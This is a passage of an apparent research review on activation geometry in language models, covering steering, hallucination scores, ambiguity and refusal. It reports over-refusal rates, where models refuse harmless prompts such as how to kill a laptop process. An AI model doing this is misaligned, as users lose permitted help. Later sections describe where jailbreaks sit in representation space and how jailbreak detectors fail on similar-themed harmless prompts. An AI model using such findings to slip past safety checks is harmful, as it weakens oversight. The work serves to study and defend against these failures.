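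Circles drawn through two activations give the most direct evidence of separate regions. Between two natural activations, speed rose to a peak, which Finlayson and colleagues call a barrier. Two synthetic activations usually shared one low-speed area with no barrier between them. In a test with 128 natural pairs, barrier height distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation. These scores measure how well barrier height identifies activations from real text, not how well it predicts wrong answers.

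An earlier experiment is consistent with this contrast. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations from features found by a sparse autoencoder. These activations lacked plateaus like those around real ones.

### Regions for refusal and for languages

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for regions linked to particular behaviour. They took the difference between a chat model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests as a direction, and mapped speed along it. Activations from refusals fell in one low-speed region and those from compliant answers in another. They then asked the model "Why is the sky blue?" and moved only the activation for the first token of the response into the refusal region. The model refused to answer, and the activations for the following tokens tended to fall there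 too.

Refusing is the wrong response to this question, so changing the activation's position caused an error. The activation had moved into a region rather than the space between two, so the experiment supports the idea that regions affect behaviour but does not show that the space between them is dangerous.

English, Chinese and Greek text also occupied separate regions in Llama 3.1 8B, and the English region was the largest. Adding the difference between the average Chinese and average English activations made the model switch to Chinese for most English inputs. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that some of the failures came from moving an activation too far or not far enough, so they adjusted the step for each token to end at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring region.

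The table compares this method with fixed-size steps, on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The remaining outputs, such as punctuation, don't belong to any particular language.

| Size of the step | Non-Chinese output, Wikipedia | Chinese output, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese output, web | Chinese output, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
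| Fixed size, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adjusted to reach the lowest speed | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best step for each token | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The adjusted steps reduced failures by a fifth on web pages, but by only 0.6 percentage points on Wikipedia. The method chose each step from the speed curve without looking at the model's output, so the improvement means that an activation's position relative to the regions has some effect on whether the switch succeeds. Finlayson and colleagues don't report where the activations ended up when the fixed steps failed. Some may have been on a barrier, and others may never have left the English region.

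### What later layers correct

Some correction also happens on ordinary text, when researchers haven't moved the activations. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine between the two contributions was about −0.2. Independent random vectors with 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, would have a cosine close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016.

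Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by changing the size of the earlier layer's contribution. When they increased it, the next layer opposed it more strongly, in nearly direct proportion up to twice the original size. Beyond that, the correction began to weaken. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often partly restored it, mainly early in the model. The next layer also cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others.

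However, this can't be the general cause of the plateaus, because researchers have also found them in GPT-2 and Phi models, which don't have the pattern of opposing neighbours. Models may correct errors in several ways, or "error correction" may be a single name for unrelated effects.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested much larger displacements in Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced the activations to two dimensions, moved those for a single sentence to points on a grid, and followed their path through later layers. Activations moved in the middle layers tended to return towards their usual path, while those moved at the very start or near the end often finished far from it. The result near the end is unsurprising, because few layers remain to correct the move. They acknowledge that such large jumps may not represent how a model responds to smaller changes.

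There is a theoretical reason to expect correction. In a network with superposition, active features interfere with one another, as in the toy models used to study adversarial attacks. To compute reliably, the network should suppress this interference while still responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction by rotating early activations until the later ones changed by more than a set amount. They rotated them along directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of two such directions. They then fitted this curve:

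(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which the plateau ends along each pure direction, α is the angle for a mixture, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If p is 2, a mixture is as effective as a pure direction. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger rotation to reach the end of the plateau.

The average p was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. Concept directions gave values above 2 in all six models tested, but the effect is small. If both pure directions end the plateau at the same angle, a p of 2.42 means an even mixture needs a displacement only 6% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions match the model's real features imperfectly, which would make p too low. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to a displacement 12% to 15% larger.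 They also acknowledge that plateaus could come from a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference.

One of the six models was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. The difference might come from the version of Gemma, or from rotating activations instead of moving them in a straight line.

### Sensitivity, incoherence and error

The two readings of these experiments can both be true because they concern different outcomes. One is that sharp boundaries make the output unstable, which would make activations between regions a risk. The other is that later layers correct displaced activations, so the model may still produce sensible text. An output is *sensitive* if a small change in the activation alters it a lot, *incoherent* if the text makes no sense, and an *error* if it is wrong for the prompt.

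| Experiments | Sensitivity | Incoherence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | Change in the final activations | No measurement | No measurement |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Change in the output probabilities | No measurement | No measurement |
| Shinkle and Heimersheim | Change in the output and in each layer | No measurement | No measurement |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Angle at which the plateau ends | A few sample texts | No measurement |
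| Finlayson and colleagues | Speed around a circle | No score for coherence | Output in the wrong language, and an unnecessary refusal |

Sensitivity is by far the best supported of the three, but it isn't a failure in itself. A point halfway between "very" and "in" has no correct next word, so the model can't get it wrong. Sensitivity leads to errors when two wordings of a question have the same correct answer but fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If the model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong. Interpolation doesn't show how often real questions fall this close to a boundary.

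There is much less evidence on coherence. Finlayson and colleagues start from the observation that models keep producing coherent text when researchers push their activations, but they didn't score any text for coherence. They also note that the size of the push often needs tuning to avoid degrading the model, so correction has limits. In one of the few examples Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give, they pushed Gemma towards both poverty and femininity, and it continued "The other day I met someone who" with a readable passage about a homeless woman. This fits Riché's conjecture that models blend familiar behaviours when features combine in a new way. But poverty and femininity are compatible, unlike refusing a request and fully complying with it.

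Correction by later layers can also hide an error. If they move a displaced activation into the nearest region, the text will read well even if that region doesn't suit the prompt. The refusal to explain why the sky is blue was presumably fluent, so a test that only detects garbled text would miss it.

### Whether real prompts reach these points

Researchers inserted all the points between regions in these experiments. A user can only type a prompt, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that no prompt would produce the same activations. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. Possible prompts can be listed one by one, so they produce only separate points in a continuous space. The paper proves that, under realistic assumptions, an activation moved by a typical steering vector has zero probability of landing exactly on one of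 these points.

The same counting argument applies to interpolation. Prompts can exactly match the interpolated activations at no more than a countable set of values of t between 0 and 1, which takes up none of the line's length. But the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that produces almost the same activation, which would probably lead to almost the same output. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models, and the activations of the prompts they tried stayed well away from the steered ones. This is weaker evidence than a proof because there are far too many prompts to try them all.

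The layer probably matters too. After the first layer, there may be no natural activation near the midpoint of "very" and "in", because the vocabulary contains no word halfway between them. In later layers, which combine information from the whole prompt, an unclear sentence could end up between two meanings even if every word in it is ordinary.

To test whether inputs near a boundary make a model unreliable, researchers would have to record activations from real prompts, without altering them, and measure how close they come to the boundary. They would also need to know the right response to each prompt, so that they could compare error rates near the boundary with those deep inside the regions. They could study requests that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, since the regions for refusal and compliance are already known in at least one model.

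## Ambiguous questions and false answers in language models

Language models sometimes write fluent but false statements, known as *hallucinations*. In three papers published in 2026, Matic Korun looked for a direct link between hallucinations and clusters without altering a model's activations, but tested it only on a very small model. Other researchers form a different kind of cluster by sampling several answers to a question and grouping them by meaning.

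### Three proposed types of failure

Every token enters a language model as a fixed list of numbers, its *embedding*, which is the same in every sentence. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, sorted the embeddings of 11 models into 40 clusters per model. On average, an embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the centre of its own cluster and 0.29 with the other centres, so the clusters were real but loose. Korun then proposed three types of hallucination:

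- *Centre drift*. The prompt gives little context, so the model drifts towards common, generic words near the centre of the whole space.
- *Wrong cluster*. The model commits to a coherent group of meanings that doesn't suit the context.
- *Coverage gap*. The prompt combines ideas that never occurred together in training, so the model ends up in a region without clusters.

Three scores should distinguish drift, a wrong cluster and a coverage gap. *Membership* is the average cosine similarity to the five nearest cluster centres, *peak alignment* is the similarity to the nearest centre alone, and *length* is the distance from the origin. Korun expected drift to have low membership and a short length, and a coverage gap to have low peak alignment. He expected a wrong cluster to have high membership, with sudden jumps between clusters as the text continues.

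None of the three types is a tie between two clusters. Peak alignment couldn't detect such a tie because, like the distance to the nearest centre, it doesn't depend on the second-nearest cluster. Korun considers the wrong-cluster type, which happens inside a cluster, the most dangerous because the model's own confidence will be high.

### The test on GPT-2

Embeddings can't show how a model handles a sentence, because they ignore context. Korun therefore wrote prompts intended to trigger each type of failure for *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), and recorded the last-layer activations of GPT-2 small while it continued them. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, far fewer than even the 7 to 8 billion of the models used in many of the activation experiments above.

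The raw activations were almost useless for comparing directions. They all pointed nearly the same way, with an average peak alignment above 0.99 for every type of prompt. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), Korun corrected for this by *whitening*, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction:

w_i = v_i · (h − μ) / √(λ_i + ε)

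Here h is an activation, μ is the average activation on ordinary text, v_i is the i-th main direction of variation, λ_i is the variance along it, and ε is a small constant. Mahalanobis distance makes a similar correction. Korun kept 256 directions and formed 40 clusters from the model's continuations of 40 ordinary prompts.

The test used 30 prompts per type. GPT-2 continued each one for up to 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds.

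| Intended failure | Example of a prompt | Mean peak alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cluster | "The bank announced record levels of" | 0.180 |
| Centre drift | "According to" | 0.172 |
| Coverage gap | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" | 0.168 |

The order matches the prediction, but the statistical support is partial. Wrong-cluster prompts scored higher than coverage-gap prompts in all 20 runs, yet the difference was significant in only 12, and in 8 after correction for multiple comparisons. After the same correction, the difference between wrong-cluster and drift prompts was significant in 3 runs, and the difference between drift and coverage-gap prompts was significant in 1.

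At the typical effect size for the clearest of these differences, a random wrong-cluster prompt would score above a random coverage-gap prompt about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Korun's thresholds, designed for the embeddings, did even worse on the whitened activations, assigning on average only 11% of the tokens to the intended type.

Agreement across the 20 runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every run used the same prompts. In Korun's earlier set of 15 prompts per type, the entropy of a token's similarities to the clusters differed between the types in 90% of the runs. With 30 prompts per type, it differed in only 5%. The effect had come from the particular prompts, and repeating the test with new seeds couldn't reveal that. Nobody has yet retested the peak-alignment result with a similarly enlarged set of prompts.

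A larger problem is that the test uses the prompts as a proxy for failures. Korun acknowledges that no labels confirm that GPT-2 produced the intended kind of hallucination, or any hallucination at all. One continuation of the bank prompt began with "deposits", which is reasonable because nothing in the prompt rules out the financial meaning of "bank". A bare "According to" has no correct continuation for the model to miss. The test also didn't compare these prompts with ones that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether failures lie farther from clusters than successes do.

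### Tokens that training missed

Korun also notes that the coverage-gap prompts contain rare or invented words, so their activations may be unusual because the model has seldom seen those tokens, regardless of how the ideas are combined. This shortage of training examples can confound any link between position and failure, and *under-trained tokens* are an extreme case.

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has its vocabulary fixed before the language model's training begins, so the vocabulary can include strings that hardly occur in the model's training text. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found strange tokens near the centre of a model's embedding space, including the username in their title. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat such strings, the models often failed. One model answered "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp".

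Lack of training explains both the token's position near the centre and the model's behaviour. Training moves a token's embedding away from its starting values mainly when the token occurs in the text, so a token that almost never occurs may stay close to where it began. For the same reason, the later layers never learn what to do with it. Moving its embedding to the middle of a cluster of well-trained tokens might make the model treat it as some other word, but it wouldn't teach the model to spell a username it had never read.

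A token's position in embedding space can still help identify such tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used signs in the embeddings to pick out suspicious tokens in many models, then prompted the models to test whether they could repeat those tokens. The method works because poor training affects a token's embedding, whether or not the token's position causes any failures.

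### Hidden clusters and real false answers

Two other studies labelled the models' outputs as true or false and reached different results. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) gave three models false claims, with and without invented citations. A randomly chosen citation raised GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate from 24% to 64%. To look for the cause inside a model, they grouped its activations with k-means and compared the share of hallucinations in each cluster. They found no obvious pattern, although two clusters had slightly higher rates.

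They had even chosen the number of clusters that brought these rates closest to 0% or 100%, which should have favoured a clear result. A weak result still doesn't rule out a link, because another language model, GPT-4.1, decided which responses were hallucinations, and it was right only 75% of the time on a benchmark for this task. Each hallucinated response also contributed activations from 5 selected layers, while each sound one contributed activations from all 32. Since activations shift from layer to layer, the rate in a cluster partly reflects which layers ended up in it.

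Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, found a much stronger relationship in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, with some randomness. The prompts included factual questions, sentences with a false premise and references to invented things. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two false completions. These included 13 of the 14 false-premise prompts, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,".

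The model's activations for a prompt, before it had written anything, predicted how often it would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.78. Akarlar also sorted the prompts into five clusters by their activations, and the clusters accounted for 55% of the variation. One cluster, which Akarlar places near the border between two kinds of behaviour, contained 12 of the 13 false-premise prompts with mixed results.

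We would expect this if prompts near a boundary were unreliable, but the clusters may also reflect the kind of prompt. False-premise sentences resemble one another in form, and the categories had very different error rates. The four multi-step reasoning questions were always answered correctly, while 9 of the 22 prompts about invented things always led to a hallucination. Clusters that only separated these categories would therefore also predict the error rate. A better test would compare prompts within one category, where the wording is similar and only the position relative to the clusters varies.

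The prompt's position also doesn't determine whether a particular answer is true, because the same activations led to both correct and false completions. The completions usually diverged at the first generated token, which the model had chosen partly at random.

Akarlar then used activation patching after that first token. Copying an activation from a false completion into a correct one made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, while the reverse made a false answer correct in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a hallucination is a region that is easy to enter and hard to leave. However, these figures come from 24 trials per layer on eight prompts. When the model answered those prompts again without patching, it was correct only 10.4% of the time, so the difference may partly reflect how rarely it answers them correctly anyway. Akarlar tested unrelated activations only when trying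 to correct false answers, so these controls can't show whether almost any disturbance would have made a correct answer false.

### Clusters of sampled answers

A system without access to activations can still measure how much a model's answers vary. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, a score from Kuhn and colleagues (2023), avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning:

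1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ.

2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. A separate language model can judge this.

3. Calculate each cluster's share of the total probability. With only the text of the answers, the share is the number of answers in the cluster divided by the number of samples.

4. Calculate the entropy of the shares.

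Suppose a model answers "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" ten times, wording each answer differently. Five answers give 256, four give 21 and one gives 255. With shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the semantic entropy is 0.94. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30. If the model answers 14 every time it is asked how many lines a sonnet has, the semantic entropy is zero.

This score applies the idea of relative membership to answers instead of positions. It doesn't measure where the question's representation lies inside the network, so answers could split evenly even if that representation were deep inside a cluster.

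Entropy also doesn't measure truth. If the model wrongly said ten times that a sonnet has 12 lines, the entropy would again be zero. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* makes this objection to most current uncertainty scores. They measure whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, so they miss false answers that the model gives consistently. They would miss Korun's wrong-cluster type for the same reason.

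### Why several right answers look like ignorance

The opposite mistake happens when a question has more than one correct answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions, one about which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack and the other about which medicine treats type 2 diabetes. The first has one correct answer, insulin, so varied answers are a sign of ignorance. Several medicines can treat type 2 diabetes, so varied answers to the second question may be a sign of knowledge.

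They separate the two with an equation. Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's distribution, after grouping answers by meaning. Then

cross-entropy of p* and p = entropy of p* + KL(p*, p)

The entropy of p* is the ambiguity of the question, which training cannot remove. The KL divergence is the mismatch between the model and the truth, which Tomov and colleagues treat as the model's lack of knowledge. When a question has a single right answer, the ambiguity is zero and the mismatch is −log p(right answer). A model that spreads its probability widely can give only a little to the right answer, so high entropy in the model's distribution guarantees a large mismatch.

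The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. One of their questions asks for a component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. They estimated p* from how often Wikipedia connects each answer with the subject, which gave 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Question | Model's answers | Entropy of the answers | Mismatch | Chance of a false answer |
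|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one right answer | One third right, two wrong answers with a third each | 1.10 | 1.10 | 67% |
| Fire triangle | One third each for heat, fuel and oxygen | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Fire triangle | 98% heat, 1% each for fuel and oxygen | 0.11 | 1.90 | 0% |

The models in the first two rows have the same entropy, but one is mostly wrong and the other is always right. No formula that uses only the model's answers can distinguish such cases, because the same distribution of answers can be accurate or inaccurate. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to K possible answers. If the true distribution equals the model's, the mismatch is zero. If the only true answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, the mismatch is at least log K, since that probability is at most 1/K.

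Using several models doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose three models are each certain of a different part of the fire triangle. Their disagreement, measured by mutual information, is as high as it can be, even though the average of their predictions almost exactly matches the true distribution.

Tomov and colleagues tested this on 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two collections that include questions with several answers. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, assuming that each of its questions has one answer. The table gives the range over six models. Each figure is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the larger mismatch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

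| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The last row matters most for the question of position. The small network received the activations for the end of the question, before the model answered, and could learn any useful pattern in them. It still did little better than guessing on questions with several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores even ranked the mismatch in the wrong order.

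However, a model can have a large mismatch without giving any false answers. In the third row of the fire-triangle table, the mismatch is large because the model nearly always answers "heat", but every answer it gives is correct, so someone deciding whether to trust an answer has no reason to reject it. The near-random results therefore show that the scores can't measure how well a model reproduces the distribution of true answers, but they are weaker evidence of how well the scores detect false ones. The estimate of p* is also somewhat uncertain because it relies on how often Wikipedia mentions an answer, which isn't the same as how likely the answer is to be correct, although counts from other collections of text gave similar distributions.

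### Predicting which answers are false

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the detection of false answers directly. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the accepted ones. Their three datasets contain different kinds of ambiguity:

- AmbigQA has questions with several readings. The most common rock in the Earth's crust is granite under the continents but mafic rock under the oceans.
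- TriviaQA is supposed to have only clear questions, but a language model labelled some of them as underspecified.
- NCQA has yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. It is small, with 234 training questions and 100 test questions.

Five language models made somewhat more errors on ambiguous questions than on unambiguous ones, even though the ambiguous questions had more acceptable answers. Accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points lower on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and 6 to 9 points lower in TriviaQA, as judged by another language model. These differences don't show that ambiguity caused the errors, because ambiguous questions may also concern less familiar subjects.

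Staliūnaitė and colleagues then tested which features could identify ambiguous questions. They used six uncertainty scores, statistics about the clusters of sampled answers, and the activations for the last token of the model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54. The number of answer clusters also scored 0.54, as did a narrow gap between the two largest clusters, which should be the best measure for finding a tie. A classifier trained on activations from a middle layer reached 0.73.

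So the activations contained information about ambiguity that the spread of the answers didn't. But the classifier could use any direction that separates ambiguous questions from clear ones, and that direction need not run between two clusters. The result was also much weaker on TriviaQA (0.56) and NCQA (0.60). A final ambiguity classifier for each model scored 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.65 on NCQA.

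To use this information, they trained two error predictors, E_u for clear questions and E_a for ambiguous ones, and mixed their results:

predicted error score = (1 − a) · E_u(x) + a · E_a(x)

Here x contains one or more uncertainty scores and a is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. In another version, a is the dataset's own label, 0 or 1. The table shows how well each version chose which of Qwen3-14B's answers to reject. A value of 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means rejecting every false answer before any other.

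| Dataset and scores | Without ambiguity | With the dataset's labels | With estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Semantic entropy was less useful on AmbigQA than on TriviaQA, but it was still far better than random rejection. The scores are therefore of some use for finding false answers, even on a dataset where they rank mismatch barely better than chance. Knowing about ambiguity improved most of the results.

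Surprisingly, an imperfect estimate of ambiguity often helped more than the labels it was trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that graded probabilities are more informative than yes-or-no labels. Another explanation fits the last row, where the labels made almost no difference but the estimate nearly tripled the result. The ambiguity classifier probably used uncertainty scores that the error predictor in that row didn't have, so its estimate also carried information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity. With all six scores available, the labels added only 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA.

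On NCQA, the labels raised the result for all six scores from 0.499 to 0.967. But this is due to the scoring rule, which counts both "yes" and "no" as correct for the ambiguous questions. A model can't get these questions wrong, so knowing which ones they are removes most of the difficulty.

The accepted answers to the real Pac-Man question include 256, the total number of levels, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. Using semantic entropy alone, the predictor gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being false. Adding estimated ambiguity lowered this to 0.0%. Yet the estimated probability of ambiguity was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the clear question about sonnets, so a small error in the estimate could have reversed the distinction.

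### Questions that the model answers too quickly

Ambiguity doesn't always make a model's answers vary. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores rise on correct responses when a clear question has several valid answers, as in the fire-triangle example. But when the question itself is unclear, a model may settle on one reading and answer confidently. In those cases, its uncertainty was lower than on questions it answered wrongly, so a detector that flags high uncertainty would tend to miss them. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked better for some models.

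The question "Who won the championship in 2024?" has no definite answer unless the sport is specified. If a model always assumes football, ten sampled answers may all name the same team, so the semantic entropy is zero even though the question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives this example and proposes measuring ambiguity without sampling answers. A language model writes possible clarifications of the question, and the method groups those with the same meaning and uses the diversity of the groups as the ambiguity score.

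The number of different answers a model gives can be a misleading sign of whether a question is ambiguous. "How many players does a football team have on the field?" has at least two readings, but the answer is 11 in both association and American football. A clear question about an obscure event may instead produce ten different guesses. Counting readings should classify both questions correctly, and the paper reports that it detects ambiguity better with much less computation.

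If a system can ask its user questions, the readings are also more useful than a score because the system can offer them as options, as in "Do you mean football or basketball?" But the number of readings doesn't show whether the model can answer any of them correctly, so the system still needs a separate check for missing knowledge. The count also depends on the model that writes the clarifications, and if that model leaves out the basketball reading, the question will look clear.

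## Requests between harmful and harmless

A request can leave it unclear whether a model should help. Developers give chat models *safety training* so that they refuse harmful requests, but the trained models still refuse some harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*, and answer some harmful ones. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a harmful request. If failures lie between clusters, over-refused requests and successful jailbreaks should both lie between the plainly harmful requests and the plainly harmless ones.

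### Measuring a request's place

In the chat model that Finlayson and colleagues studied, refusals and compliant answers occupied separate regions. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the representations of harmful and harmless requests were also separate in three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

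Researchers often measure a request's place with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations. The simplest version uses the line between the two group means. If z is the representation of the request's last token, μ_0 the mean of the harmless requests and μ_1 the mean of the harmful ones, the request's place on the line is

t = (z − μ_0)·(μ_1 − μ_0) / ‖μ_1 − μ_0‖²

This gives 0 at the harmless mean, 1 at the harmful mean and 0.5 halfway. A trained probe usually uses a slightly different direction, but it also reduces the whole representation to one number. The meaning of that number depends on the training labels, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may score the same request differently from one that separates refused from answered requests.

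### Harmless requests with alarming words

The question "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" contains an alarming word, but any model should answer it. XSTest measures how often models refuse such questions, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. OKTest has 300 similar prompts. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on a range of open models. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

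| Model | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.8% | 10.7% |

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the responses, and any reply without a substantive answer counted as a refusal. Some of the smallest model's "refusals" may therefore be failed attempts to answer.

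From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, each larger Qwen3 model refused fewer harmless prompts and also blocked more jailbreaks, with the share blocked rising from 45% to 80%. If the models differed only in how readily they refuse, those that refused fewer harmless prompts would also have blocked fewer jailbreaks. The larger models must therefore separate harmful from harmless requests better, although these results don't show how their representations differ.

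Dang and colleagues also plotted XSTest prompts alongside seven families of jailbreaks in three dimensions, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the jailbreaks overlapped with the XSTest prompts. Llama answered about 232 of the 250 XSTest prompts and refused only 18, but the plots don't distinguish the two groups. Testing whether position explains over-refusal would require comparing the positions of the refused prompts with those of the answered ones.

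### A detector that fails on harder harmless prompts

Many detectors look accurate because their developers test them on harmless prompts that are nothing like the harmful ones. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, show how much this choice can matter. Their detector measures how a model's uncertainty changes as it reads a prompt:

1. At each token, take the activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and convert them directly into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers.

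2. Calculate the entropy of these probabilities. A prompt of T tokens gives a sequence of T − 1 entropies.

3. Calculate the share of steps at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. A higher share counts as more suspicious.

One study compared three collections of harmful prompts first with ordinary harmless prompts, then with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which are similar in theme to the harmful ones.

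| Model | AUROC with ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC with harmless prompts on similar themes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to 0.5. All three scores were below that, so the detector tended to rank these harmless prompts as more suspicious than the other group.

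The prompts labeled harmless included requests to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, to write a fictional biography of an identity thief, and to write an email that prompts a user for login credentials. Careful readers could disagree about whether the email request is harmless, so some of the apparent errors may come from doubtful labels.

The detector probably responds to the form of a prompt more than to its harmfulness. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, which had not been trained to refuse requests, yet the detector still separated ordinary harmless prompts from harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy and leave a comparison with simple measures of length and topic to future work.

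Dang and colleagues also tested a different score, based on how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and its performance also depended on which harmless prompts were used for comparison. Across ten models, it often separated harmful prompts from school maths problems very well, but separated them less well from general harmless instructions. Neither score measures a request's position, so these results don't show where borderline requests fall. But they show that a high AUROC against ordinary prompts is poor evidence of how a detector will score borderline ones.

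### Where jailbreaks lie

Wei and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks lay apart from both harmless inputs and refused harmful inputs, rather than between the two groups. They used inputs that paired an openly harmful text request with an image, and divided them into those the model refused and those it answered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, separated harmless inputs from both harmful groups. The second separated the refused inputs from the answered ones.

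On this evidence, the model represented these inputs as harmful but still answered them. Many of the harmful answers also warned about risks or illegality, which is consistent with this. Wei and colleagues contrast this explanation with an earlier hypothesis that images stop a model from telling harmful inputs from harmless ones.

Two other measurements are only weak evidence against jailbroken inputs lying midway between refused and harmless ones. Jailbroken inputs lay closer to their own mean than refused or harmless inputs did, but the same would be true of a tight group halfway between the other two. Linear probes also sorted inputs into the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers, but a linear probe can identify a group that lies between two others. For example, if an input at position x gets scores of −x, 1 and x for the left, middle and right groups, the middle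 group scores highest wherever x is between −1 and 1. The evidence against a midpoint therefore comes mainly from the principal components.

Dang and colleagues' plots show no single region containing all jailbreaks. The seven jailbreak families differ in location and spread, and some overlap with harmless inputs. The researchers treat the plots as qualitative and say the plots can't rule out a shared safety direction in the full space.

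The two studies also measured different things. Wei and colleagues used the representation of the last input token, before the model wrote anything. Dang and colleagues used what one layer added to the residual stream, averaged over up to eight steps of the response. Dang and colleagues also didn't separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, although Llama blocked 38% of the jailbreaks without any added defence. Each family's cloud may therefore mix two groups that Wei and colleagues would have plotted separately.

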